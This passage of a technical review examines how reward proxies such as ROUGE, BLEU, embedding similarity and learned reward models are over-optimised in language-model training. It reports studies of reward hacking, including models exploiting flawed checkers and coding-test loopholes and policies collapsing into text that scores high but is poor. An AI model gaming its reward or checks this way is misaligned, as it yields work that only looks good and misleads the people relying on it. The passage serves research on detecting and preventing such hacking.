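Accuracy also treats every wrong ranking as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that some errors do no harm and that others speed up learning. They study a simplified model with one prompt and a fixed list of answers. Each answer y has a logit ℓ(y), a number that the model converts into a probability:

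$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{\ell(y)}}{\sum_z e^{\ell(z)}}$$

Each answer also has a vector φ(y) that describes its features, and training adjusts a set of weights on those features. If r is the reward and r̄ its current average under the policy, exact policy-gradient training changes the logits at the rate

$$\frac{d\ell(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)\,\|\varphi(y)\|^2 + \sum_{z\neq y}\pi(z)\,\big(r(z)-\bar r\big)\,\varphi(z)\cdot\varphi(y)$$

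The first term comes from the answer's own reward. The sum comes from other answers, which affect y if their features resemble its features. If the answers have nothing in common and every vector has length one, this reduces to

$$\frac{d\ell(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

An answer's logit therefore grows only if its reward is above average, and the growth is proportional to the answer's current probability. A common answer that is slightly above average can grow faster than a rare excellent one. From this Shang and colleagues derive five kinds of error, each a mismatch between the proxy reward and the true goal:

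| Error in the proxy reward | Effect on progress towards the true goal |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful, because it can cause reward hacking |
| A bad but likely answer gets a middling score, above the average | Harmful, because training can stall on it |
| An answer gets a wrong score that is below the average | Usually benign, unless it is one of the best answers |
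| A very unlikely answer gets a wrong score | Benign, for a limited time |
| A mediocre but likely answer gets a low score | Beneficial, because training avoids stalling on it |

Their simulation of the last case uses five answers. The best has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1. In one of the runs, the policy starts with a probability of 5 per cent for the best answer, 50 per cent for the mediocre one and 15 per cent for each bad one. The average reward is then 0.05 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.45 × 1, which is exactly zero. If the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the average is −0.9. The formula gives these initial rates:

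| Answer | Starting probability | Growth of logit, true rewards | Growth of logit, mediocre answer scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad answer | 15% | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre answer's logit grows eight times as fast as the best answer's. An answer gains probability only if its logit grows faster than the probability-weighted average rate, which is 0.135. The best answer's logit grows more slowly than that, so the best answer becomes less likely at first despite having the highest reward. With the wrong score for the mediocre answer, the best answer gains probability from the start.

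The policy can eventually recover, but slowly. Once it gives the mediocre answer 99 per cent of the time and the best answer 1 per cent, the average reward is 0.802, and the best answer's logit grows at only 0.01 × 0.198, or about 0.002. The mediocre answer's logit initially grew 200 times as fast. In the simulations, the policy stayed near the mediocre answer for longer when the best answer started out rarer, whether training used exact gradients or sampled answers.

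Shang and colleagues also prove that the extra delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. If its starting probability is p, learning takes at least on the order of p^(−14/13) with the true rewards and at most on the order of 1/p with the wrong one. These exponents are close, so the theorem alone is of little use for estimating the delay at ordinary probabilities, and the simulations are better evidence.

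Reward variance at the start of training would not have predicted this result. It is 0.82 with the true rewards and 0.19 with the wrong one, yet the model learns faster with the wrong one. The variance under the true rewards collapses later, when nearly every sample is the same mediocre answer.

This theory also helps explain BLEURT's hotel review. A model trained by imitation would rarely write such a review for an unrelated sentence, so BLEURT's error should have been benign at first. But the guarantee for unlikely answers weakens exponentially with training time. When all the feature vectors have length one, each extra unit of time means that an answer must start out e^10, or about 22,000, times less likely for the guarantee to cover it. Yan and colleagues trained for thousands of steps, which may have been long enough for a rare error to become common.

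It also suggests that the errors Huang and Baldwin found are less dangerous than BLEURT's. If a metric is too harsh on a slightly flawed translation, training may favour a better one. Correlation with human ratings does not distinguish scores that are too low from scores that are too high.

### When partial credit backfires

Shang and colleagues tested how middling rewards affect Qwen3-1.7B. They added two instructions to each of 4,000 prompts. In one dataset, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. They trained the model with GRPO, giving it either half a point for each instruction it followed or one point only if it followed both.

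When the model started out much more likely to follow one instruction than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding it only when it followed both instructions could teach it both. When the two instructions were about equally hard, either reward tended to work.

However, the stricter reward was not reliably better. When full success was rare initially, the model learned both instructions in about half of the runs with the stricter reward and neither in the rest. In the failed runs, it had probably produced too few complete successes to learn from. Shang and colleagues also found other pairs of instructions that the model learned quickly with partial credit and failed to learn without it. Whether partial credit helps or hurts therefore depends on what the model can already do, and a developer would have to measure the starting success rates to judge it.

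### Does agreement predict the result of training?

If only some errors do harm, a measure of accuracy that ignores the others should predict training results better. For a pair of answers in which people prefer y_w to y_l, ordinary accuracy counts the reward model as correct when r(y_l) < r(y_w). The harm-aware version of Shang and colleagues requires only that

$$r(y_l) < \max\{\,r(y_w),\ \bar r\,\}$$

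A wrong ranking no longer counts against the reward model if the worse answer scores below the policy's average, because training is unlikely to make that answer more common.

They trained four small language models on each of 13 reward models and again used ArmoRM in place of human judgement. The harm-aware measure usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy, but its rank correlation with the gains stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, predicted the gains even less well.

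One of the 13, a 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model, shows how much the result can depend on the policy. It ranked 82.8 per cent of pairs correctly. The last column gives the trained model's win rate against its starting version, as judged by a GPT model.

| Language model | Change in ArmoRM score | Best change from any of the 13 | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
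| OLMo-2-1B | +0.28 | +0.28 | 62.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.22 | +0.37 | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, base version | −0.97 | +2.26 | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −1.95 | +0.46 | 0.9% |

This reward model gave the best results of the 13 for OLMo but very poor results for the smaller Llama model. A developer who looked only at its accuracy would have had no reason to expect that failure.

The low correlations should be interpreted cautiously, because the other 12 reward models all improved the smaller Llama model by similar amounts, between 0.35 and 0.46, and any measure would struggle to rank results that close. Accuracy also varied little, from 78 to 86 per cent. The correlation also depends on the judge. Shang and colleagues repeated the experiment on this Llama model with a Skywork reward model as the judge instead of ArmoRM, and their published figures give a rank correlation of about 0.76 between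 ordinary accuracy and the gains. However, five of the 13 reward models in that version also belonged to the Skywork family, and those five produced the largest gains. Accuracy may therefore have measured similarity to the judge as much as quality.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) shows a similar pattern. In one group of eight strong reward models, benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the language models trained on them with PPO all finished between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best language model. A reasonable interpretation is that a reward needs a certain amount of accuracy, but beyond that point higher accuracy does little to predict how good the language model will be.

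BLEUBERI provides the closest evidence for an overlap score. Chang and colleagues had five language models each write a set of references. For each set, they compared how often BLEU agreed with people when using those references with how well a model performed after training on them. The correlation was 0.34, which they describe as moderately strong, but with only five points, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this far from zero more than half the time. Four of the trained models scored about the same, and the fifth, trained on Gemini's overlong references, did much worse. The comparison can therefore help identify a very unsuitable reference writer, but it can't rank the others.

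The 0.34 figure and the 0.4 limit are not directly comparable, because Chang and colleagues varied the references for one score and calculated an ordinary correlation, while Shang and colleagues varied the reward model and calculated a rank correlation. But neither result supports choosing a reward based only on how well it agrees with people.

Agreement with people may better predict the results of training if it covers a reward model's reasons as well as its choices. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. How often they chose correctly only weakly predicted the results of training, but a score that also checked their reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with those results on one benchmark, HelpSteer3. A reward model that chooses correctly for bad reasons may fail once training changes the answers it judges. BLEU and ROUGE give no reasons,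 so a developer would have to inspect which matching words produced each score.

### Middling scores in similarity rewards

Graded similarity scores give some credit to almost any answer on the right topic. These results suggest that if the model already writes one of these answers often, that answer's middling score could be enough to slow training. This is an inference, because neither Razin and colleagues nor Shang and colleagues trained on BLEU, ROUGE or embedding similarity.

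Suppose the model can give three answers to the drug question. It copies the reference, "the drug does not cause sleepiness", 5 per cent of the time, writes the false "the drug does cause sleepiness" 50 per cent of the time, and writes the correct "it will not make you drowsy" 45 per cent of the time. ROUGE-L scores them 1, 0.91 and 0.17, and the average is 0.58. The simplified formula then gives these rates:

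| Answer | ROUGE-L | Growth of logit |
|---|---|---|
| "the drug does not cause sleepiness" | 1.00 | +0.02 |
| "the drug does cause sleepiness" (false) | 0.91 | +0.16 |
| "it will not make you drowsy" | 0.17 | −0.19 |

ROUGE gives the highest score to a correct answer, but the false answer's logit grows nearly eight times as fast as that answer's. The low score for the correct paraphrase is also harmful, because it leads training to push down one of the best answers.

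Real models may do better than this. The simplified formula assumes that the answers have nothing in common, but the false sentence and the reference share five words, so training a neural network on one would probably make the other more likely too. Shang and colleagues show that a mediocre answer need not block the best one when their features are similar, and that rewarding the mediocre answer can even be necessary. Partial credit for overlap could therefore lead a model towards a good answer, but in this example the model would still have to add "not", which raises ROUGE-L by only 0.09.

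The same reasoning may help explain why BLEU worked best in BLEUBERI on prompts where the model's first answers scored lowest. On those prompts, the model had no common, fairly high-scoring answer to settle on. Chang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the differences in BLEU on the other prompts may have been noise.

A threshold is one way to remove middling rewards. Zhang and colleagues used one in their Tibetan experiment, partly to avoid amplifying noise from poor answers, but answers above it still received graded scores. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* instead turns its combined similarity score into a pass or fail. The pass mark starts low and rises during training, so an answer that was good enough early on later gets no reward.

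The rising pass mark also addresses a weakness of strict rewards. If the mark starts too high, every answer in a group fails, and if it stays too low, every answer passes. In both cases the rewards are equal and GRPO learns nothing. A graded score avoids most of these ties, but some of the differences it rewards are only in wording. A threshold also does not change the ranking, so a false sentence that scores higher than a correct one still passes whenever the correct one does.

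## How far can a proxy be pushed before quality falls?

Training on a flawed score often improves a model at first and harms it later. Researchers have proved that this can happen with almost any proxy, and they have measured at what point quality starts to fall for learned reward models. There is much less evidence about BLEU, ROUGE and embedding similarity.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J(π) be the average proxy reward of a policy π, and J*(π) its average on the true goal. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

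$$J(\pi) < J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi')$$

Moving from π to π′ would then raise the proxy and lower quality. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy score never lowers quality.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot can only clean a room or leave it, because it never scores a worse set of rooms above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic, worth 1, above cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2 together.

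Language models pick their answers at random, which makes the condition much harder to meet. Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt:

| Answer | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1 |
| Acceptable | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Bad | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the good, acceptable and bad answers correctly. But a model that always gives the acceptable answer averages 0.2 on the proxy and 0.9 in quality, while one that gives the good and the bad answer half the time each averages 0.5 on both. The second model scores higher on the proxy despite its lower quality, so the proxy and quality form a hackable pair.

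Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy can normally be hacked, meaning that some change of policy raises the proxy score while lowering true quality. If the set of policies includes every small change to some policy's probabilities, the only unhackable proxies are a constant score and a score that ranks all the policies exactly as true quality does. For a single prompt, the second kind must equal true quality times a positive number, plus a constant. Neither BLEU, ROUGE nor any reward model comes close to meeting this condition. Restricting the set to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy does not help.

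Nearly every proxy is hackable under this definition, so it cannot separate good proxies from bad ones. A proxy counts as hackable if a harmful step exists, even though training may never take that step. The definition also counts cases that are unlikely to matter, such as an excellent but very rare answer that the proxy scores too low. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". They conclude that in practice developers must limit either the policies a model can reach or the amount of optimisation, which leaves open how much optimisation is too much.

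### A reward model in place of people

Finding the turning point directly would require human judgements at many stages of many training runs, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its output, the gold score, as the true goal. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n selection or by PPO, and tracked the gold score.

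They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone. Let u be the share of the model's possible answers that score below a given answer. For a single sample, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples its density is nu^(n−1), because the other n − 1 samples must all score lower. The average of log u under this density is −1/n, so

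$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log(n\,u^{n-1})\big] = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For best-of-16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or 1.84. Even best-of-60,000, the largest selection that Gao and colleagues tried, reaches only about 10.

The formula assumes that no two answers tie. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, point out that in general it gives only an upper bound on the KL divergence. In the earlier drug example, where selecting the best of 16 by ROUGE returns the false sentence 81 per cent of the time, the KL divergence is 1.42.

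Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients α and β differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α is how fast quality improves early on, and β is how strongly the proxy's flaws pull it back down. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero:

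$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad\qquad \alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

Putting these distances back into the curves gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | α/β | e^(α/β) |

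For example, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n would peak at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 or about 148 samples. The gain would fall to zero at d = 4.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law from data up to n = 1,000, and the law held when they then ran the experiment with 60,000 samples. The reinforcement learning law is less certain. It cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite, and they chose it because the alternatives fitted worse.

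The fall itself needs explaining, because plain noise would not cause one. Suppose the proxy is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with proxy score s, the average quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\cdot\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

This always rises with s, so noise makes the gain smaller than the proxy indicates but never makes quality decline. Quality can decline only if the proxy's errors are related to quality or change as the model's text becomes less like the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues think the second condition explains most of the β term.

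### What moved the peak

Larger proxy reward models were safer to optimise. For best-of-n, the coefficients α and β both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed and β fell as the proxy models grew.

More data also helped, though the coefficients did not follow a clean formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons clearly improved results, but going through the same comparisons four times did not.

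Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. This bears on the argument that overlap rewards failed in 2017 because the models were weak, since the stronger policy exploited the reward about as much as the weaker one. However, Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

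Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a limit found with one method does not apply to the other. An explicit KL penalty acted like early stopping. It raised the policy's proxy score at a given divergence but not its gold score, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can look quite different. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 by the same proxy was a sentence about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55. The gold model, which was itself only a larger proxy, therefore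 scored a wrong answer above the right one.

### How the limit grows with data

Gao and colleagues could not say how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit in a simplified model in which the true quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the policy stays within a KL divergence of K, its gain Δ in average quality satisfies, for every positive t,

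$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K). For best-of-16, this bound is 1.92σ. Selecting with a perfect reward would gain 1.77σ, so the bound is fairly tight.

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and a policy has no information about the rest. If a share p of these answers is relevant to a given prompt, the two limits together are

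$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Optimising beyond K ≈ log(pM) therefore adds risk and is unlikely to improve quality much. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this limit on the KL divergence by only log 2, or about 0.69.

They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, each trained on M comparisons, where M ranged from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score that selection could reach rose in line with √(log M) (R² between 0.95 and 0.99). A plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the exact formula is not settled, but under both formulas the returns from more data shrink quickly.

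The rule describes how a budget should grow, but it can't determine the budget because p is unknown. Aouad and colleagues also leave tests with human preferences and with actual policy training to future work.

### Curves for similarity scores

These laws all describe learned reward models, and nobody has shown that they hold for overlap scores. The closest measurement is a 2020 best-of-n experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, in which the quality of summaries selected by ROUGE peaked early. They published the curve up to a KL divergence of about 6.6 but did not fit a formula to it. Best-of-n can also only pick summaries that the model might have written anyway. A policy gradient can move the model much further from its original output, as the broken summaries of 2017 show.

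No one seems to have published a curve of this kind for BLEU or embedding similarity. The closest result is BLEUBERI's slight drop between 1,000 and 5,000 training prompts, which may be noise.

The coefficients may not transfer to ROUGE. In the reward-model experiments, more parameters or more data made the proxy safer, but ROUGE has no parameters and isn't trained on comparisons, so M has no meaning for it. The general shape, a rise followed by a fall, probably does transfer, since the human judgements for ROUGE had that shape.

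### When a KL penalty helps

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy makes rare but enormous errors. The paper treats the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. If the error is independent of quality and light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are exponentially rare, the penalty works, and loosening it keeps raising quality as long as quality has no upper limit.

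A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are more common than any exponential decline would allow:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad\text{for all } t>0$$

In that case, a policy can get a high average reward by very rarely giving a vastly overrated answer. Suppose it moves a probability of 1/t onto answers that score above t. The average reward rises by about one point or more, whatever t is. The increase in KL divergence depends on how rare such answers were to begin with. The table compares a heavy tail, where a share t⁻³ of answers scores above t, with a light tail, where the share is e⁻ᵗ.

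| Threshold t | How often the policy gives such an answer | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

When the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can exploit them with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, so no penalty on that divergence can prevent the exploit. The policy behaves like the starting model nearly all the time and gains nothing in quality. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

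Existing reward models don't seem that bad. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores two open reward models gave to random and generated text had mostly light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models scored too highly. A policy that used the best of these 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in reward.

BLEU, ROUGE and cosine similarity avoid this failure because each has a maximum score. But a bounded score can still favour wrong answers, and a KL penalty does not correct that. In the drug example, the optimal policy at β = 0.25 gave the false sentence 68 per cent of the time. A small KL divergence does limit how far quality can fall. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of any measure between 0 and 1 can change by at most √(KL/2). At a divergence of 0.02, quality can fall by no more than 0.1. At 1.84, the figure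 for best-of-16, the limit is 0.96, which is almost no protection.

Quality can also fall when a proxy's errors are light-tailed, if those errors depend on the quality of the answer. Kwa and colleagues use this to explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. They describe a proxy that scores very good and very bad answers exactly but is noisy for middling ones. The noise averages to zero, but middling answers get nearly all the extreme scores, so selecting only the highest-scoring answers mostly picks middling ones. ROUGE's errors also depend on quality, as the false sentence about the drug shows.

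### Correlated proxies

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proposed a definition of reward hacking that is closer to practice. A score counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward on the starting model's behaviour. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for this proxy earns less true reward than the starting model did. On the best-of-n curve, over-optimisation begins at d = α/(2β), but hacking by this definition begins only at α/β, where the gain over the starting model has fallen to zero. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition and notes that it is less strict than the 2022 definition.

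From the correlation r, Laidlaw and colleagues derive a lower bound on the true reward. For single answers, a short argument leads to it. Rescale the true reward and the proxy so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the starting model π₀, and call the results a and b. Then b = ra + √(1 − r²)e, where the error e also has mean 0 and variance 1. Averaging over the new policy π gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[b] = r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[a] + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]$$

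The average error under π is at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence, χ² = E_π[π/π₀] − 1. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[a] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[b] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

If the right side is positive, the true reward has improved. For best-of-n, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If the proxy scores are normally distributed, the bound guarantees an improvement only above a certain correlation:

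| Samples | KL divergence | Gain in proxy, in standard deviations | χ² | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.42 | 3.27 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 7.26 | 0.76 |

The guarantee covers choosing among fewer candidates when the proxy correlates less strongly with human judgement. In the ratings that Böhm and colleagues used in 2019, ROUGE-L had a rank correlation of 0.27 with human judgement, and their learned reward had 0.51. Taken at face value, the guarantee would cover choosing the better of two summaries by ROUGE-L but not the best of four, and the best of four by the learned reward but not the best of eight. The comparison is rough because those summaries came from several systems and a few human writers, while the bound needs the correlation on one model's own answers. The bound also describes the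 worst case, and if the proxy's errors were purely random, selection would keep helping at any positive correlation.

The bound suggests penalising the χ² divergence instead of KL. If training makes an answer 1,000 times as likely, its contribution to χ² is scaled by about 1,000, but its contribution to KL is scaled only by the logarithm, 6.9. Laidlaw and colleagues tried both penalties on a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The true reward started at 16.37. It fell to 9.16 without a penalty, but rose to 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with χ². The results for the two penalties differ by less than the spread between KL runs, so the main benefit was preventing the collapse. Both results use the best strength for each penalty, which a developer could not pick without the true reward.

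### Predicting and detecting the turn

Quality can fall almost as soon as training starts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports GRPO runs on a flawed automatic checker, each with only 320 sampled answers. The share of answers that the checker accepted rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. The starting model already exploited the checker in more than half of its answers, so there was no early improvement that stopping sooner could have preserved. In translation, *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (2024) trained models on a learned quality score and used BLEURT as a separate check. BLEURT scores fell from the start in one setting but never fell in another.

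In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) did 325 training runs on coding tasks with known loopholes and recorded when at least half of the sampled answers used one. Some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach that point, so the starting rate doesn't determine the timing. The order of the prompts, the learning rate, the number of samples per prompt and chance all affected it too.

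Deng and colleagues then built a simulator that tracks, for each prompt, the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It draws simulated samples and updates the probabilities using rules fitted to real runs. After being fitted on ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median onset of hacking in a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3 per cent. Estimates from five real runs of the larger model were off by 23.5 per cent, mostly because five runs are a small sample. They also used the simulator to find an order of prompts that let training run almost twice as long before hacking took over.

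Measuring when reward hacking begins depends on a program that can recognise it. A program can do this for loopholes in coding tests, but it can't reliably tell whether a model earned a high ROUGE score by cheating or by writing a good summary. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) faces the same difficulty with open-ended answers. It dates the onset of hacking from the gap between the reward from a judge with a deliberately added bias and the same kind of reward without that bias. The unbiased reward is available only because the researchers added the bias themselves.

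Yang and colleagues' reward model estimates how uncertain each of its scores is, which ROUGE does not do. They subtract a multiple of that uncertainty from the score, so unfamiliar answers get lower rewards. This reduced over-optimisation in best-of-n selection. Their example of over-optimisation is a policy that had collapsed into repeating words such as "quality" and "compliance". Its output scored 7.1 on the proxy and −0.9 on the gold model.

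### Stopping without a trusted judge

The proxy's own curve offers no sign of the peak, since it keeps climbing as quality falls. The training loss is not much better. *EvalStop* (2026) compared several rules for stopping runs that had begun to over-optimise:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Stop every run at a fixed point | Stopped 64.5% of healthy runs too |
| Stop when the loss levels off | Caught 38.3% of bad runs and stopped 24.7% of healthy ones |
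| Stop on a separate evaluation | 98.3% of the runs it stopped were bad, and it stopped 1.5% of healthy ones |

A separate evaluation is therefore worthwhile, and it can be small. Comparing ten saved versions of a model with the starting version on 100 prompts each takes 1,000 judgements, or about 17 hours at a minute each. The standard error for each version is about five percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse like that of the ROUGE-only summariser but too large to show exactly where quality peaks.

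If even that is not feasible, a developer can track measures that the reward does not include, such as length, repetition or a different kind of metric. These catch gross failures, but the other metrics can rise for a while before a run collapses, as COMET and UniTE did in the BLEURT experiment.

A large change in the model during training may also warn that quality is falling. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained a model briefly on each of several rewards separately and trusted the reward that changed it least. In every setting they tried, this led them to choose the reward for correctness over rewards for extras such as brevity. The method helps choose between rewards but doesn't show when to stop training. A large change also doesn't always mean lower quality, since a good reward would move a poor starting model a long way.

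The remaining option is to fix a limit in advance, ideally from an earlier run on a similar task that people judged. The scaling laws suggest setting it low. On the best-of-n curve, stopping at half the peak distance keeps 75 per cent of the greatest possible gain, while going to twice the peak distance keeps none of it. On the reinforcement learning curve, the figures are 85 and 61 per cent respectively.

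## Does a similarity reward beat imitating the reference?

Every similarity reward needs a reference, and a model can be trained directly on that reference with SFT. SFT doesn't require sampling or scoring answers, and it has no score to hack. A similarity reward is therefore worth the extra computation and the risk of hacking only if it produces a better model than SFT does.

The strictest similarity reward would not. Suppose an answer earns 1 if it matches the reference y* word for word and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then the probability of the reference, and its gradient is

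$$\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x) = \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$$

The reward's gradient is the SFT gradient multiplied by the model's probability of the reference. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two objectives have the same best policy. But if the model gives the reference a probability of one in a million, the reward's gradient is a million times smaller than the SFT gradient.

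A softer score can give credit to a paraphrase, whereas SFT treats every answer except the reference as equally wrong. The model also trains on its own answers, so it can learn from the mistakes it makes. And it can write out some reasoning before it answers, which most references don't include. However, the developer has to sample several answers per prompt, and flaws in the score can affect what the model learns.

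### Embedding similarity against SFT

*RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) is the most direct test. It compares three ways of training three base models on two instruction datasets, TULU and INFINITY, with 100,000 examples from each. The first is SFT. In the second, the model samples eight answers per prompt, and the reward for each is the cosine similarity between its embedding and the reference answer's. The third is SFT followed by training with that reward.

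The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, corrected for answer length. AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The reward uses the larger of two embedding models.

| Model and dataset | SFT | Embedding reward | SFT, then embedding reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TULU | 4.1 | 7.2 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TULU | 8.3 | 14.2 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, TULU | 14.1 | 20.1 | 20.5 |
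| Llama-3.1-8B, INFINITY | 14.9 | 10.8 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, INFINITY | 21.0 | 30.4 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, INFINITY | 37.1 | 42.2 | 46.5 |

The reward alone beat SFT in five of the six cases, but the TULU results depend heavily on the length correction. On that dataset, the reward-trained models wrote answers 28 to 49 per cent shorter than the SFT models. Without the correction, the 32-billion-parameter model won 10.4 per cent of comparisons after reward training and 10.9 per cent after SFT. The two Qwen models' gains on INFINITY are more reliable because they appear with or without the correction.

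Wang and colleagues also report that training on the reward beat SFT on most of 18 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills. Part of that advantage comes from the reward changing the model less. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, SFT on TULU lowered Llama's score from 65.4 to 57.0, while training on the embedding reward left it at 65.5. SFT used a learning rate 30 times as high as reward training did on Llama and ten times as high on Qwen, so SFT at a lower rate might have caused less forgetting.

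The embedding reward alone also did not improve Llama's ability to follow precise instructions. SFT on TULU raised its IFEval score from 18.0 to 58.4, while training on the same data with the embedding reward lowered it from 18.0 to 13.7. Cosine similarity probably changes little when an answer has the wrong number of paragraphs or uses a forbidden word.

SFT followed by training on the similarity reward beat SFT alone on AlpacaEval in all six cases, with either embedding model. This is the paper's strongest result, although the second stage also added training. A comparison with longer SFT, as in BLEUBERI, would have shown how much of the gain came from the reward.

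*Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) found a smaller difference. It adapted a 760-million-parameter model to long documents at the time of use. SFT averaged 17.0 on 12 tasks. Two rewards, one for exact matches and one for the cosine similarity of the network's internal vectors, averaged 17.5 and 18.0, though not necessarily in that order.

### Learning from a stronger model

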